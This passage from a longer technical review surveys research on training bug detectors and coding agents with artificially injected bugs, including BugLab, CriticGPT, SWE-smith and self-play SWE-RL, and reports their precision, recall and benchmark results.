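Wang and colleagues' examples are artificial, and so are those of most systems that learn to find bugs, because nobody has millions of labelled real ones. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, tried to make artificial bugs harder by training two models against each other, in a system called BugLab. A selector picks a small edit that damages a correct Python function, and a detector has to name the place and undo the edit, or answer that there is no bug. The training goal is

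max over selectors, min over detectors: average of L(damaged function, repair)

where L is the detector's loss, a number that is high when the detector gives the right repair a low probability. The two models take turns. The selector proposes five bugs per function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then learns to prefer the bugs with the highest loss.

The researchers tested the detector on functions with randomly inserted bugs and on 2,374 real bugs that programmers had fixed. These are the results for their graph-based model, in percent, including the boolean operators that the flipped-operator benchmark lacks:

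| Wrong operator | Place found, inserted bugs | Place found, real bugs | Right repair given the place, inserted | Right repair given the place, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 83.9 | 33.7 | 79.3 | 66.1 |
| Boolean | 71.8 | 27.6 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Arithmetic and similar | 83.0 | 27.2 | 85.2 | 54.3 |

Wrong boolean operators are harder to locate than wrong comparisons but almost trivial to repair, since the only real alternative to `and` is `or`. The detector locates all three kinds of bug far less often in real code. Wrong comparisons make up 17% of the collected real bugs and wrong boolean operators 8%, although the collection covers only mistakes that one of BugLab's small edits can produce.

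The detector did worst on correct code, classifying only 53.8% of unaltered functions as bug-free. The researchers checked 1,000 of its warnings on popular Python packages and found that 19 pointed to real bugs.

Equivalent mutants, which are edits that don't change what the code does, caused some of the false alarms. Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` mean the same, but the detector often suggested changing one to the other. It had learned to do this because BugLab treats every edit by the selector as a bug and never runs the code to check.

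He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, give two reasons why detectors trained on artificial bugs fail on real code. Real bugs differ from artificial ones, and correct code outnumbers buggy code, by about 2,000 to 1 in one estimate they cite. They first trained a detector of misused variables on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with artificial bugs. It was nearly perfect on test data of the same kind. When real bugs replaced the artificial ones, its recall, the share of bugs it caught, dropped by 56%. After they added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 3%.

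Their remedy is to train in two phases. For wrong operators, the first phase used about 150,000 artificial bugs and as many correct functions. The second phase used 872 real bugs among 73,015 correct functions, so the model could adjust to real mistakes and their rarity. The test set had 491 functions with a real wrong operator and 41,303 without. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

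| Training | Precision | Recall | Bugs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bugs only | 9.7 | 49.1 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 47.7 | 25.9 | 127 | about 140 |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 13.0 | 41.6 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Artificial, then artificial but rare | 26.9 | 5.9 | 29 | about 80 |
| Artificial, then real and rare | 52.3 | 44.0 | 216 | about 200 |

Making artificial bugs rare in the training data led the detector to report so few bugs that it missed 94% of the real ones. Real examples were necessary to maintain recall. Two-phase training cut false alarms by more than 90%, and the detector missed only 25 of the 241 bugs it had caught when trained on artificial data alone.

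That improvement is weaker evidence about flipped operators than it seems. The researchers then ran the detector on 1,118 GitHub projects and inspected 100 of its 2,102 operator warnings. Six were bugs, 14 were false alarms and 80 were matters of style, mostly `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. The real fixes in the training data include many such style changes. After the researchers filtered these out, 255 warnings remained, and 37 of the 100 they checked were bugs. A detector trained on real fixes learns to flag style problems as well as errors like a reversed `<`.

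### Bugs that people inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a different source of artificial bugs to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes code reviews. Paid contractors added subtle mistakes to ChatGPT's answers, described each one as a reviewer would, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write reviews that would rank highly.

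Contractors found the ranking easier when they knew the mistake in advance, and they agreed with one another more often than they did on unaltered code. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The full method caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Matching this result by scaling up the model alone would have taken roughly 30 times the initial training compute.

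Some of this carried over to mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, where contractors preferred the critic model's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones, which the researchers name as a key limitation. The critic also reported nonexistent problems far more often than human reviewers did. The main tests used code with a known bug, so they don't measure how often the critic would reject a correct function.

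### Agents that practise on injected bugs

Coding agents now train on bugs injected into whole projects. *SWE-smith* creates some bugs by reversing real changes and others with 13 kinds of rule-based edit, one of which changes operators. Only 40% of the rule-based edits broke a test, and the pipeline drops the rest, which are either harmless or untested. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix a sample of the 50,000 bugs and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,016 of its successful attempts. Qwen's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%.

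To see which bugs teach most, they trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data from each source:

| Source of the training bugs | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| A language model told to insert a bug | 5.7 (± 1.5) |
| Rule-based edits | 8.6 (± 1.8) |
| A language model rewriting a function from its description | 8.8 (± 1.7) |
| Reversals of real changes | 9.2 (± 1.7) |

The last three are too close to tell apart, so easily made rule-based edits seem to be about as useful as the more realistic bugs. But the rules include removing loops and shuffling lines, and one task can combine several edits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flipping a single operator.

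Other researchers have a lower opinion of flips as training material. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces such tasks, classes a flipped comparison as a trivial mutation with "limited learning signal". The best evidence for this view comes from Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Like BugLab, their method pits a bug-maker against a bug-fixer, but one 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles, and the bugs are in real projects with tests. If the fixer succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the bug-maker's reward is

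1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A bug that the fixer solves 20% of the time therefore earns 0.64, and one that it always solves costs 0.8.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, more than training on issues and tests that people had written. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model mostly made one-line changes such as `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and its score rose least. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of old changes worked best. The reward formula hardly mattered, since a plain reward for any valid bug did almost as well.

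Sonwane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing deliberate bugs with the accidental ones described earlier. A model trained on 1,200 successful repairs of accidental bugs scored about 2 points higher than one trained on roughly twice as many repairs of deliberate bugs.

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learned to turn correct code back into the buggy code programmers had written. Four recent agents fixed only 32% to 48% of the bugs it produced. When software engineers compared these bugs with real issues, they judged the artificial bug more plausible in 56% of cases, which suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart. The study did not train a repair agent on the new bugs, so their value as training data is still unknown.

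These agent scores count solved GitHub issues, which is only loosely related to noticing a wrong operator. The agent trained on SWE-smith failed most often while still searching for the faulty code, so training could raise its score by improving its search. Wang and colleagues' results on flipped prefixes and the two detectors' operator scores measure the ability to notice a wrong operator much more directly.

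Training on execution traces could teach a model what an operator does. A trace records the values of a program's variables line by line as it runs. For the list `[1, 2]`, the trace of the original `below_zero` shows the balance going from 0 to 1 to 3 before the function returns False. With `balance >= 0`, the trace stops at 1 and the function returns True. Changing one token changes both the length of the trace and the result, so a model has to account for the operator to predict the trace correctly. Meta included such traces in the training of Code World Model, which Wei and colleagues used as the starting point for both their self-play version and the version trained on human-written issues. Their experiment therefore can't measure what the traces contributed.
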